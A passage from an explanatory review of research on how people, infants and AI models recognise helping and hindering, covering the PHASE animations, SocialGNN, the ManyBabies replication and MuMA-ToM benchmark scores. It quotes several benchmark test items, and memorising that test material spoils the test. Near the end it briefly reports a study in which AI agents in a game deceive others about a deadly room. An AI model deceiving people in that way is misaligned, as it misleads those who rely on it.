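They tested the idea on *PHASE*, a set of 500 animations that Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues published in 2021. Each lasts 10 to 25 seconds and shows two agents in a walled space with coloured landmarks and up to two movable objects. A physics engine computes the collisions, and a planning program chooses the agents' moves. The agents differ in size and strength, and each sees only what is in front of it. An agent may be too weak to move an object without the other's help, or the other may take the object away. Because the program assigns the goals, each animation has a correct answer. The most common answer among human viewers was correct for 97% of the goals and for 99% of the relations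 between the agents (friendly, neutral or adversarial).

Netanyahu and colleagues also built an inverse-planning model for these scenes, called SIMPLE. It starts with 15 guesses, each of which specifies the agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths. For each guess $h$ it simulates what would have happened and compares the result with the animation:

$$P(s_{1:T} \mid h) = e^{-\beta \sum_t \lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t \rVert}$$

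Here $s_t$ is the actual state of the scene at time $t$, including where everything is, and $\hat{s}_t$ is the simulated state. The closer the simulation stays to the animation, the higher the likelihood. With β at 0.05, a guess whose total error is 40 units smaller than another's makes the animation about 7.4 times as probable. SIMPLE then picks a stretch of the animation, usually one where the simulation went badly wrong, proposes a new guess from that stretch, and repeats the process six times.

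On 100 test animations, SIMPLE identified 87% of the goals and 88% of the relations. Two neural networks that learned from other animations in the set identified 40.5% and 48.5% of the goals, and 77% and 61% of the relations. This is weaker evidence against the visual account than the scores suggest, because SIMPLE had the big advantage of running the same planner and physics engine that had produced the animations. A person watching two strangers has no such access to how they work. The planner also assumes that the agents know each other's goals, so none of these scenes involves a helper who is mistaken about what the other agent wants.

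Malik and Isik's own network, SocialGNN, turns each frame into a graph. Each agent and object is a point with a position, speed, angle and size, and a line joins two points when the things they represent are touching. The network condenses each graph into a list of numbers, combines these lists over time, and then classifies the relation as friendly, neutral or adversarial, without representing what either agent wants.

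The model was trained to predict the judgements of 308 people because viewers often saw relationships that had not been programmed into the animations. When neither agent had been given a social goal, viewers still called about two thirds of the animations friendly or adversarial. For instance, two agents that are independently trying to move a blue ball to a green landmark look like partners.

On animations similar to the ones it had learned from, SocialGNN came close to the level at which people agree with each other, and it did better than SIMPLE. A similar network without the graph did worse, even when Malik and Isik gave it the same information about contact as a plain list. SocialGNN also did worse without the graph's lines for contact between agents and objects, even with the lines between agents still in place. On YouTube clips of real people, with lines for who was looking at whom,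 SocialGNN was better than the networks without a graph at recognising mutual gaze, joint attention and similar exchanges. SIMPLE can't take such clips as input.

When the layouts and goals were new, SIMPLE did better than SocialGNN but needed thousands of times as much computing power. SocialGNN still approached the level of human agreement, so it handles new scenes much better than the ten cues of 2009 did. Malik and Isik also measured how well each model predicted which animations people would rate alike. On the new scenes, both models had a correlation of 0.51 with people's judgements. Each still had a correlation of about a third after they removed what it shared with the other, so the two models were capturing partly different information.

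The 2009 objection therefore applies only partly to SocialGNN, which transfers fairly well and can distinguish friendly from hostile behaviour, something the ten cues could barely do. But "friendly" covers agents who happen to share a goal as well as those who help, and "adversarial" covers rivals who want the same ball as well as those who hinder. To say that one agent is helping another, an observer has to know what the other is trying to do, and SocialGNN did not have to work that out.

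Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, extended SocialGNN to predict each agent's goal as well as the relation, and compared it with SIMPLE and with 200 people on the 100 test animations. The average person got 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations right. These figures are lower than those from 2021 because they count each person's mistakes, whereas the 2021 figures counted only the most common answer. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with the spread of people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. The correlations were below 0.6 for SocialGNN and all the other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google released in 2025.

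SocialGNN failed most clearly in scenes where two agents want the same object in different places, which often leads to a tug-of-war. It got the relation wrong in every one of these scenes and frequently took the two agents for partners. Two agents pulling an object in different directions have the same lines of contact in the graph as two agents carrying it together, and in both cases everything moves more or less together. SIMPLE got 91% of these relations right, because a shared destination would not produce such jerky, conflicting movement. It was less accurate on the goals, with 59% correct compared with 76% for people, and often mistook a rival for a hinderer.

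These results need some caution. Judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only about 11 such scenes. Several of the researchers had built SIMPLE, which again used the simulator that made the animations. Unlike Malik and Isik, the researchers scored the models against the program's labels instead of human judgements.

Another of Ying and colleagues' comparisons is harder to explain by SIMPLE's advantages. They tested an inverse-planning model that had no physics and received only facts such as "the agent is touching the ball". It was good at recognising when two agents were neither helping nor hindering each other, but it identified only 35% of their goals in those scenes. So reasoning about goals isn't enough either, because the observer also needs a good idea of what the agents can physically do.

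The evidence suggests that adults do both. People can often see at a glance whether two agents are on good or bad terms, and a visual model that represents contact predicts those judgements well with little computation. To identify whose goal an action serves, or whether two agents holding the same object are rivals or partners, people seem to need something closer to inverse planning. Brain imaging in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (2026) supports this division, since visual and inverse-planning models each explain some neural responses that the other does not.

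The two processes may also be connected. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that SIMPLE is too slow to be a realistic account of how people make snap judgements, and they suggest training a fast network to reproduce the conclusions of slow inference. If the brain does something similar, people may see helping directly in familiar situations because they, or their ancestors, have in effect worked out such cases before.

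### Infants and the hill

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies can tell helping from hindering before they can talk. They showed 6- and 10-month-olds a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character then pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the infants could choose between the helper and the hinderer, most reached for the helper. If babies can tell the two apart, either visual cues are enough or people start to reason about goals very early.

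But the helper and the hinderer also differed in ways unrelated to anyone's goal. The climber bounced happily after reaching the top, so infants might have liked whoever came with the bouncing. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues got infants to prefer the hinderer by having the climber bounce after being pushed down. However, Hamlin later found that 6- to 11-month-olds preferred helpers even when there was no bouncing. Infants might also have liked the helper because it moved the same way as the climber, since babies are known to favour those who imitate others or move in time with them.

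An experiment from 2013 is harder to explain in these terms. A puppet repeatedly reached for one of two toys, and then barriers blocked its way to both. Ten-month-olds preferred a character that removed the barrier in front of the toy it had reached for to one that removed the other barrier. Neither character copied the puppet's movements. The infants' preference also depended on what the helper had seen beforehand, which did not change how the helpful act looked.

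A variant of the puppet show with the bear and the two rabbits separated opening the original box from giving the bear access to its toy. The bear first struggled to open its box, and the rabbits helped it. After the toys had changed places in front of the rabbits, 15-month-olds again favoured the rabbit that opened the box containing the bear's toy, but 8-month-olds favoured the one that opened the original box. At 8 months, infants generally do not yet understand that people may open a box to get what is inside. The younger infants may therefore also have been reasoning about a goal, but the wrong one. Both rabbits made the same movement and the bear did not react, so imitation and signs of pleasure at the end can't explain these preferences.

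All of this assumes that infants prefer helpers, but the largest test so far found no such preference. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents through the ManyBabies collaboration. They published their plan in advance, tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, and included 567 in the analysis. Just under half (49.34%) chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

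The sample was large enough for this result to count against a strong preference. If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points either way, so a true preference of 60% or more would be very unlikely to produce it. The team had also reported that infants who watched until they lost interest were more likely to pick the helper or the character that pushed the object up. They withdrew that finding in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025), but the main conclusions did not change.

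The commentator in Interaksyon's *Are we moral blank slates at birth?* pointed out that Hamlin was the senior author of the replication. The commentator accepted the result but warned against concluding that babies have no moral sense, since they may need more time to learn the difference, or something more complicated may be going on.

The main research reply has been to analyze all the experiments together. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an updated meta-analysis, combined 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old. It covered many situations besides the hill, including characters who comforted others or shared things fairly. The estimated preference for the well-behaved character was 64% (95% confidence interval 61% to 68%). It hardly varied with age or type of situation, but it differed between live shows and films. The analysis found no sign that researchers had left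 disappointing results unpublished, but larger studies found smaller effects, which is a reason to suspect that 64% is too high.

Both findings could be right if the hill is a poor way to bring out a preference that infants show in other situations. That would be a little surprising, though, because the type of situation made so little difference in the meta-analysis. Infants may also be able to tell helping from hindering without caring which character they reach for. When infants' brain activity was recorded in a version with a box instead of a hill, a signal that researchers associate with social perception was stronger for hinderers than for helpers, but a signal associated with attention was not.

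The 2009 maze experiment used the infant work only as motivation, so its results are unaffected. Two arguments from infancy are now weaker: that helping must be easy to see because babies see it, and that people must be born ready to reason about it. The best evidence that infants consider what a helper knows comes from smaller experiments with toys and boxes, which no collaboration on the scale of ManyBabies has yet repeated.

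## How do people and machines compare on the same questions?

MuMA-ToM, which Shi and colleagues presented in 2025, is the main test for comparing people and general-purpose AI models on the same questions about social goals. It has 900 questions about 225 simulated scenes, each with two people in an apartment. There are 300 questions on each of the three unknowns: a person's belief about the physical world, their social goal and their belief about the other person's goal. Each question has three options, so random guessing would get about 33.3% right.

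### How the scenes come about

Shi and colleagues generated the scenes with VirtualHome, a simulator of household activity. For each scene, their program picks one of four furnished apartments and scatters objects around it. The program also gives each person an object to find or move, a social goal and a starting belief, which may be true, false or uncertain. A planner then computes each person's actions.

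In 150 of the scenes, the two people talk according to a simple rule. If they are in the same room and one of them is unsure enough where an object is, he asks the other. She tells him what she believes if her goal is to help, and contradicts what she believes if her goal is to hinder. Her belief may be wrong in either case.

In the other 75 scenes, nobody speaks. The program makes both people want the same kind of object in different places but provides only one, so one person has to move it after the other has put it down. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, then turns the events into a story, makes the dialogue sound more natural and fills in the question templates.

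MuMA-ToM splits the information between video and text. When the people talk, the text gives their conversation and the video shows what they do. When they don't talk, the text describes half of the events and the video shows the other half. MMToM-QA, an earlier test with one person per scene, covered the whole scene in both video and text, which made it hard to tell what a model had learned from each. The MuMA-ToM videos average about 36 seconds and the texts are short, so a good memory for long passages gives little advantage.

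### A question of each type

In one of the belief questions, the text gives John and Mary's conversation, and the video shows John finding the beer on the coffee table, as Mary had suggested. The question assumes that Mary has been trying to hinder John, and asks where she was *least* likely to have believed the beer was: on the coffee table, in the kitchen cabinet or in the fridge. The answer is the coffee table.

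In one social-goal question, Kevin asks where the magazine is, and Jessica tells him it is in the bedroom cabinet. The video shows that the magazine isn't there. The question asks what Jessica's social goal is, assuming she knows what is in the cabinet. That assumption rules out an honest mistake, so she must have been trying to hinder him. Shi and colleagues balanced the right answers between helping and hindering. Acting independently therefore seems never to be the right answer, and anyone who noticed this could get half of these questions right by guessing between the other two options.

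The question about Sarah, David and the book asks for a belief about another's goal. The text describes David putting the book on the desk, and the video shows Sarah moving it to the coffee table. The options are:

- She believed that David had put the book where he wanted it, and moved it to help him.
- She believed that he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to hinder him.
- She believed that he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to help him.

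Only the last option explains what she did. The right answer is a true belief about the other person's goal in half of the questions of this type, and a false belief in the other half.

Each question leaves only one of the three unknowns open, because otherwise several answers would fit. The belief question states Mary's social goal, and the conversation shows that she knows what John wants. The social-goal question states what Jessica knows about the cabinet, and the conversation again provides the rest. In the question about Sarah, each option pairs a belief about David's goal with a social goal.

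This makes the answers clear, but it also makes the task easier than ordinary social life, where nobody tells an onlooker that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet. The test can't show how well a person or a model would weigh all three unknowns at once. Unlike the 2009 maze experiments, it also doesn't measure whether they are confident to the right degree.

Another weakness of the question about Sarah is that someone could probably answer it without seeing the text or the video, because the options mention that she moved the book to the coffee table and two of them are self-contradictory.

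### The human baseline

Shi and colleagues recruited 18 adults through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Three people answered each of 90 questions drawn at random from the 900, giving 270 answers. They were right 98.9% of the time on beliefs, 94.4% on social goals and 87.1% on beliefs about another's goal, for an average of 93.5%.

With about 90 answers per type, these figures are fairly uncertain. The standard error of a proportion $p$ from $n$ answers is

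$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For beliefs about another's goal, $p$ is 0.871 and $n$ is about 90, so the formula gives 0.035. A 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, or 7 percentage points. The formula is inaccurate close to 100%, so the ranges in the table use a variant, the Wilson interval.

| Question type | People's score (%) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 98.9 | 94 to 100 |
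| Social goal | 94.4 | 88 to 98 |
| Belief about another's goal | 87.1 | 79 to 93 |
| All | 93.5 | 90 to 96 |

The true ranges are probably somewhat wider, because the calculation treats the 270 answers as unrelated. Each person gave about 15 of them, so one careless participant could lower the score noticeably. The baseline also depends on only about 18 wrong answers. The percentages are what 1, 5 and 12 mistakes would produce if the sample contained 29, 30 and 31 questions of the three types. Even so, people seem to find it harder to work out what one person thinks another wants than what someone believes about a beer.

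Shi and colleagues also report that at least two of the three people chose the right answer 98.9% of the time, which would be 89 of the 90 questions. If individual mistakes had fallen at random, the majority would have been wrong on one or two questions, so people's mistakes look more like lapses of attention than shared misunderstandings. The human standard could therefore be either the roughly 93.5% that one person gets alone or the nearly 99% that three people get by voting.

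### Machine scores since 2024

The first models tested were multimodal, meaning they accept images or video as well as text. The best of them in 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 56.4%. GPT-4o scored 50.6%. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini the whole video, but they gave GPT-4o one still frame for every two seconds, with notes on when people spoke. The other general-purpose models scored between 42.7% and 52.8%.

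These averages conceal large differences between types of question. Llava 1.6 34B, a model that anyone can download, got 93.6% of the belief questions right, nearly as many as people did. It got only 27.5% of the questions about what one person believes about another's goals, worse than guessing.

Two obvious attempts to improve the models' scores failed. Telling them to think step by step lowered GPT-4o's score to 45.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 54.5%. Shi and colleagues also trained another model, VideoLlama 2, on about a thousand similar household videos labelled with what the people did, and its score fell from 51.1% to 37.3%.

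The next set of scores, from 2025, is not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues gave the models no video. The models instead read an event record, a text list of who did and said what. Gemini 1.5 Pro had listed the actions in each video, and GPT-4o had filled in gaps using the accompanying text. For example, if the video showed someone grabbing "some object" and the text mentioned juice, the record would probably say juice. In Shi and colleagues' own use of this method, filling in the gaps raised the accuracy of the listed actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. A model that reads such a record doesn't have to interpret most of the visual information itself, but it does take on some errors from the record.

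GPT-4o scored 63.6% on event records, 13 points more than on still frames. Zhang and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.4%, OpenAI's o3-mini 70.0% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 82.6%. The ordinary version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 55.3% on the same text, 27 points less than the reasoning version. But DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, so reasoning at length doesn't guarantee a good score.

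OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is the newest general-purpose model with a score of its own on this test. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.5%. The prompt told the model to answer from a written story, so it too worked from text. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) reports 75.7% for the same model, also working from text. The table shows the main results in per cent.

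| Who or what answered | Input | Belief | Social goal | Belief about another's goal | All | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 | Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Still frames and text | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 | Shi and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Video and text | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 | Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Event record | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 | 63.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
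| DeepSeek-R1 | Event record | 74.7 | 53.3 | 62.3 | 63.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| o3-mini | Event record | 74.0 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 70.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Event record | 95.3 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 82.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Text | | | | 75.7 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Text | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 85.5 | Liao and colleagues |

No newer model has taken this test without help. Qian and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside their own reasoning method, and Liao and colleagues tried Gemini 3.5 Flash only on two other tests. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 have since come out and would probably do better.

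### How much the set-up matters

The ten-point difference between the two scores for GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance, since each comes from all 900 questions and has a margin of error of about 3 points. The two groups used different prompts and may have used different texts. Prompts alone can make a difference of this size. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.7% to 68.4% when Qian and colleagues told it to test each option for contradictions, and to 64.8% when they told it to keep a ledger of what each person had seen, believed and wanted. The same prompts raised the score of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 46.3% to 56.0% and 49.4%, respectively. In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored higher than GPT-5.4, at 80.8%.

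GPT-4o's scores vary even more. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 41.8% for it with step-by-step prompting, 22 points below its score on event records. The paper also reports 58.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, and 58.9% for Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These scores seem to come from only part of the test. A figure such as 31.1% is impossible with 300 questions, but all the figures fit a sample of 90, 90 and 100 questions of the three types. A sample of that size would give each overall score a margin of error of about 6 points, much too small to explain the 22-point difference.

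We therefore can't learn much about a model from a single score unless we also know the input and the prompt. These numbers don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is worse at understanding people than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, because nobody has tested the two under the same conditions.

### How far the gap has closed

In 2024 the best general-purpose model was 37 points behind people. GPT-5.4 is 8 points behind on its better result. Part of the narrowing comes from giving models text instead of video. The fairest measure of progress compares only models that read text, whose scores rose 22 points, from 63.6% for GPT-4o to 85.5% for GPT-5.4.

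Most of this rise had already happened in 2025. GPT-5.4's lead of 3 points over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could be chance. But GPT-5.4 is about 9 points better on beliefs about another's goal and about 6 points worse on plain beliefs.

GPT-5.4 trails people by about 9 points on questions about beliefs (give or take 4), 10 on social goals (give or take 6) and 5 on beliefs about another's goal (give or take 8), though the last difference could be chance. People are ahead on the first two even though the model had the advantage of reading about the events while people had to watch them. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the event records contain mistakes that a careful viewer would not make. Researchers could measure it by giving people the event records or giving the newer models the videos, but none of these studies seems to have done either.

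Several methods that add components to a language model now score between 94% and 96%. This is as good as one person answering alone, but lower than the score for three people voting.

### What a high score requires

A program without a language model can also match people on this test. Qian and colleagues wrote rules that turn each story into a list of events, work out what each person could have seen and choose the option that fits, and the program answered 93.7% of the questions correctly. They had refined the rules by looking at the test questions, though not the answers, so the program may rely on regularities in how Shi and colleagues generated the scenes. One rule might be that if a speaker knows what is in a cabinet and the listener finds nothing there, the speaker is hindering. On BigToM, a test with more varied stories, the same approach got only 6.75% right.

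Qian and colleagues conclude that tests like this may overstate how much theory of mind a model has. Their result shows that a model can reach a human-level score without a general understanding of people. It casts less doubt on the scores of models like GPT-5.4, which nobody had adapted to these templates. If a general-purpose model gets 85% right without having already learned the answers, it has at least applied something it learned elsewhere.

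That condition is hard to check. Shi and colleagues made the test publicly downloadable on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models. The 2024 models came out too early to have been trained on it, but later ones might have been. There is no direct evidence that they were, and GPT-5.4-mini's 46.3% suggests that a recent model doesn't automatically do well.

Yi and colleagues raise a different objection, that such tests mostly measure how well someone reads a story and keeps track of what happened. They had an ordinary program keep a checked record of where everything was and what each person had seen or heard. With that record, GPT-4o's score rose to 88.8%. On this view, many of the failures came from losing track of these facts and had little to do with reasoning about minds.

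There are two reasons not to accept this argument fully. First, models make mistakes even when they have a correct account of what happened. GPT-4o still scored only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of the actions. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the mistakes that remained on MuMA-ToM and MMToM-QA, and in 27 of them the record was right but the model reasoned badly from it. For example, it decided that a woman who saw some chips and left them where they were must have been looking for chips. Second, keeping track of what each person has seen is arguably a large part of theory of mind, since a child has to do it to say where Sally will look for her marble.

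The scenes are also narrow. They all involve two people in a home, and the only social goals are helping, hindering and acting independently. The people are simulated, so a hinderer always either says something she believes to be false or moves an object. Real people can also mislead someone with a true statement, stay silent, or help in a way that suits themselves. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs real videos and larger groups. For now, a score of 85% or 95% applies only to short scenes in which the answer follows from a few facts, and the question includes the ones an onlooker would usually have to guess.

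## What mistakes do general-purpose models make about helping and hindering?

A model can misjudge a scene by misreading the video, or by identifying what happened correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion about why. Shi and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the multimodal models of 2024. It matters which kind was more common, because better vision won't correct wrong conclusions about events the model already identifies correctly.

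### Taking any answer for help

In one scene, Michael asks Jessica where the beer is, and she sends him to the fridge, which has no beer in it. The task is to assume that Jessica knows what is in the fridge and pick the *least* likely explanation: that she was trying to help Michael, trying to stop him finding the beer, or indifferent to what he wanted. The right answer is that she was trying to help. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the 2024 comparison, instead picked trying to stop him as the least likely.

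Jessica went to wait in the living room and did not try to stop Michael when he went to the kitchen. This fits hindering at least as well as helping, because someone who has just sent a man to the wrong place has no reason to stop him going there. In Gemini's explanation, her waiting and not stopping him meant that she seemed happy for him to find the beer, and she had made it easier to find by telling him where it was.

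Shi and colleagues conclude that Gemini treated giving information as help, even when the information was false. To illustrate what this misses with invented figures, suppose the three social goals are equally likely at first and Jessica knows the fridge has no beer in it.

| Jessica's social goal | Chance that she answers | Chance that her answer is "the fridge" | Posterior from the fact that she answered | Posterior from what she said |
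|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Hindering | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Acting independently | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

That she answered is very weak evidence of whether she was helping or hindering, because a liar has to answer too. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing what she said with what she knew.

Gemini's explanation also mentions Michael finding the beer. If Gemini thought he had found it in the fridge, it had also misread the video, and its mistake was less purely one of reasoning than Shi and colleagues suggest. It had understood the word "least", since it called helping the most likely of the three. Other models may sometimes miss that word. Liao and colleagues examined 30 social-goal questions that GPT-4o got wrong when they removed one component of their method. In 12 of them, its answer matched what had visibly happened, and all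 12 were "least likely" questions.

The models' habit of assuming help can't explain all their mistakes. A model that always assumed help would get about half of the social-goal questions right. None of the general-purpose models of 2024 did that well, so they must also have made other kinds of mistakes, such as reading real help as indifference.

### Why hindering was harder

Most of the models could work out what a speaker believed when told in the question to assume she was helping, but they had much more trouble when told to assume she was hindering. Shi and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two cases, so the size of the difference is unclear.

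If Mary is helping John and tells him the beer is on the coffee table, she believes it is there. A model can get this right by repeating what she said. If she is hindering him, the model has to recognize that she would mislead him by naming a place where she thinks there is no beer. The coffee table is then the place where she is least likely to believe the beer is. A model that takes her words as sincere will wrongly conclude that she believes it is there.

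The outcome can add to the confusion, because John finds the beer where Mary sent him even though she meant to mislead him. If she is helping, her words, her belief and the outcome are all consistent.

### Missing the carrot

In another scene, Michael is looking for a carrot and Mary tells him it is in the microwave. It isn't, and the question includes the assumption that she knows what is in there, so she must be hindering him. Gemini answered that she was helping. According to Shi and colleagues, the model could not detect the carrot in the video, so it could not determine whether her advice had worked.

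Objects in these videos are often small, and a hand or a cupboard door may hide them as someone picks them up. People have the same difficulty, but they usually guess the object from the context. Gemini also sometimes reported actions that never took place. In one scene it reported that Michael took wine from a bathroom cabinet when he had not, which made a lie about the wine look like good advice.

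Poor vision explains only part of Gemini's answer about Mary. If she knows what is in the microwave, she would direct Michael there to help him if the carrot were inside and to hinder him if it were not. An observer who can't tell whether the carrot was there has learned almost nothing about her social goal and should stay undecided. Gemini acknowledged that the video did not show the rest of Michael's search, but it still found no evidence of hindering, because Mary had replied directly and understood his request. It seems to have made up for the missing evidence by assuming that people who answer questions are being helpful.

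Liao and colleagues describe a similar mistake that doesn't depend on video. In their example, Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, although what she knows suggests it isn't. Without a step that tracks who said what, their method can treat her statement as fact. Her advice then looks helpful, even though her statement is the only evidence that the carrot is there.

### How much was due to poor vision?

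Shi and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o the true list of actions, so it no longer had to interpret the video. Its score rose by less than 3 points, which could be due to chance, and at 53.2% it was still 40 points below people's.

This is good evidence that reasoning was the main problem, but the exact figure is doubtful. Oddly, GPT-4o later scored 10 points higher with event records that contained some mistakes than it had with accurate ones. The prompts and the format of the records probably differed, so not having to watch the video could add anywhere from about 3 to 13 points. Even 13 points would leave most of the gap unexplained.

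The test also understates the importance of vision in one respect, because a model often needs to both see and reason correctly. Suppose a model sees what matters in 60% of scenes and, independently, reasons correctly about 30%, so that it does both in 18%. Perfect vision would raise that to only 30%, while perfect reasoning would raise it to 60%, and all the remaining failures would then come from vision. Vision should therefore matter more as models get better at reasoning about hindering.

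### Remedies that failed in 2024

Shi and colleagues tried three ways to improve the models without changing how they worked. The simplest was adding "Let's think step by step" after the question, which lowered GPT-4o's score by about 5 points and made it worse at all three types of question. Of the eight models they tried this with, four did worse and the other four gained less than 2 points each. Gemini's explanation of Jessica's behaviour suggests why. It already went through the evidence and the options one by one, but it relied on the assumption that answering a question is helpful, and more steps from that assumption would lead to the same conclusion.

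After fine-tuning, or further training, on captioned household videos, VideoLlama 2 scored little better than guessing. Its score on belief questions fell from 70.1% to 42.7%. When Shi and colleagues trained it for longer, it became unable to answer with A, B or C, which suggests that the training had damaged its general ability to answer questions. The captions also left out why people acted as they did, so we can learn little from this result about whether training on examples of helping and hindering would work.

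The third attempt used SimToM, which prompts a model to work out what a character knows and then answer from that character's point of view. SimToM takes only text, so GPT-4o received Gemini's description of each video and scored 47.6%. Compared with GPT-4o on still frames, it did slightly better on social goals (43.5% against 39.6%) and much worse on beliefs (54.6% against 67.9%). In Jessica's case, the question already said that she knows there is no beer in the fridge, so taking her point of view added nothing. The model still had to infer that a person who knows this and says "the fridge" is misleading someone.

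### When longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models came later, and some of them did much better than ordinary models on MuMA-ToM while others did not. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a general pattern by comparing five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three other theory-of-mind tests, all of them text only. HiToM has stories with deceptive characters and up to four levels of belief about belief. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, including emotions and desires. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

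| Model | Type | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
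| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

Within each family, the reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed, and the amount of reasoning made the biggest difference there. OpenAI's o3 got 83.8% of the HiToM questions right at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest. The setting hardly mattered on ToMATO.

Some reasoning was still better than none. Asking ordinary models to think step by step raised DeepSeek-V3's score on HiToM by about 6 points and Qwen3-32B's by about 12. When Gong and colleagues made the reasoning model Qwen3-8B answer after at most 1,500 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They think long reasoning about other minds tends to go wrong because, unlike in mathematics, a model has few ways to check its intermediate steps and may abandon a correct first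 answer.

A limit on answer length may explain part of this. Where they could, the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, so many of them may have hit the limit before the model reached a conclusion. In that case, forcing a model to answer at 1,500 tokens would raise its score even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

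The answer options also caused errors. HiToM offers 15 possible locations, and the reasoning models often went through the list looking for a reason to pick each one instead of following the story. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%, but lowered the score of the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B from 55.7% to 51.0%. MuMA-ToM has only three options, but each states a possible motive, and a model looking for evidence that "she was trying to help" can usually find some.

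Reasoning at length and answering directly also succeeded on some different questions. On the most deeply nested HiToM questions, both versions of Qwen3-32B solved the same 58, the reasoning version alone solved another 49, and the ordinary version alone solved another 39. Choosing the right version for each question would have solved 146, compared with 107 for the reasoning version. For now, the best amount of reasoning seems to depend on both the model and the question. All nine models are old by now, and the newest ones may be better at stopping their reasoning at the right point.

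### Do newer models still assume cooperation?

The social-goal scores that Liao and colleagues report for MuMA-ToM show that GPT-5.4 doesn't always assume cooperation, although it may still lean that way. About 150 of the 300 questions involve hindering. GPT-5.4 answered 254 correctly, so even if it made no mistakes about helping, it must have recognised about 104 of the 150 cases of hindering, or 69%. GPT-4o answered 171 correctly, which it could have done while recognising only about 21 of those cases.

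Smaller models may not have improved as much. Liao and colleagues report 53.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 46.3% for InternVL3.5-8B, two multimodal models from 2025 that anyone can download. Both scores are close to what a model would get by always assuming help.

Some recent models make the opposite mistake and doubt honest help. In *Four Bridges* (2026), AI agents play a game in which only one of them knows about a deadly room and may warn the others or deceive them. Some of the 237 agents that received a warning from an honest informed agent openly doubted it. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94% of all games, and the rate was similar whether the informed agent was deceptive or honest, unless it disclosed what it knew. These results suggest that whether a model assumes cooperation depends partly on the situation. They don't show that models have become suspicious in general,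 because playing a game where others may lie is quite different from watching two people in a kitchen.

A model can also answer a question about a social goal correctly while misjudging what the people know. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota et al., 2026) illustrates this with a version of the marble story. Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob did not see her move the ball, so he should think that she also believes it is in the box.

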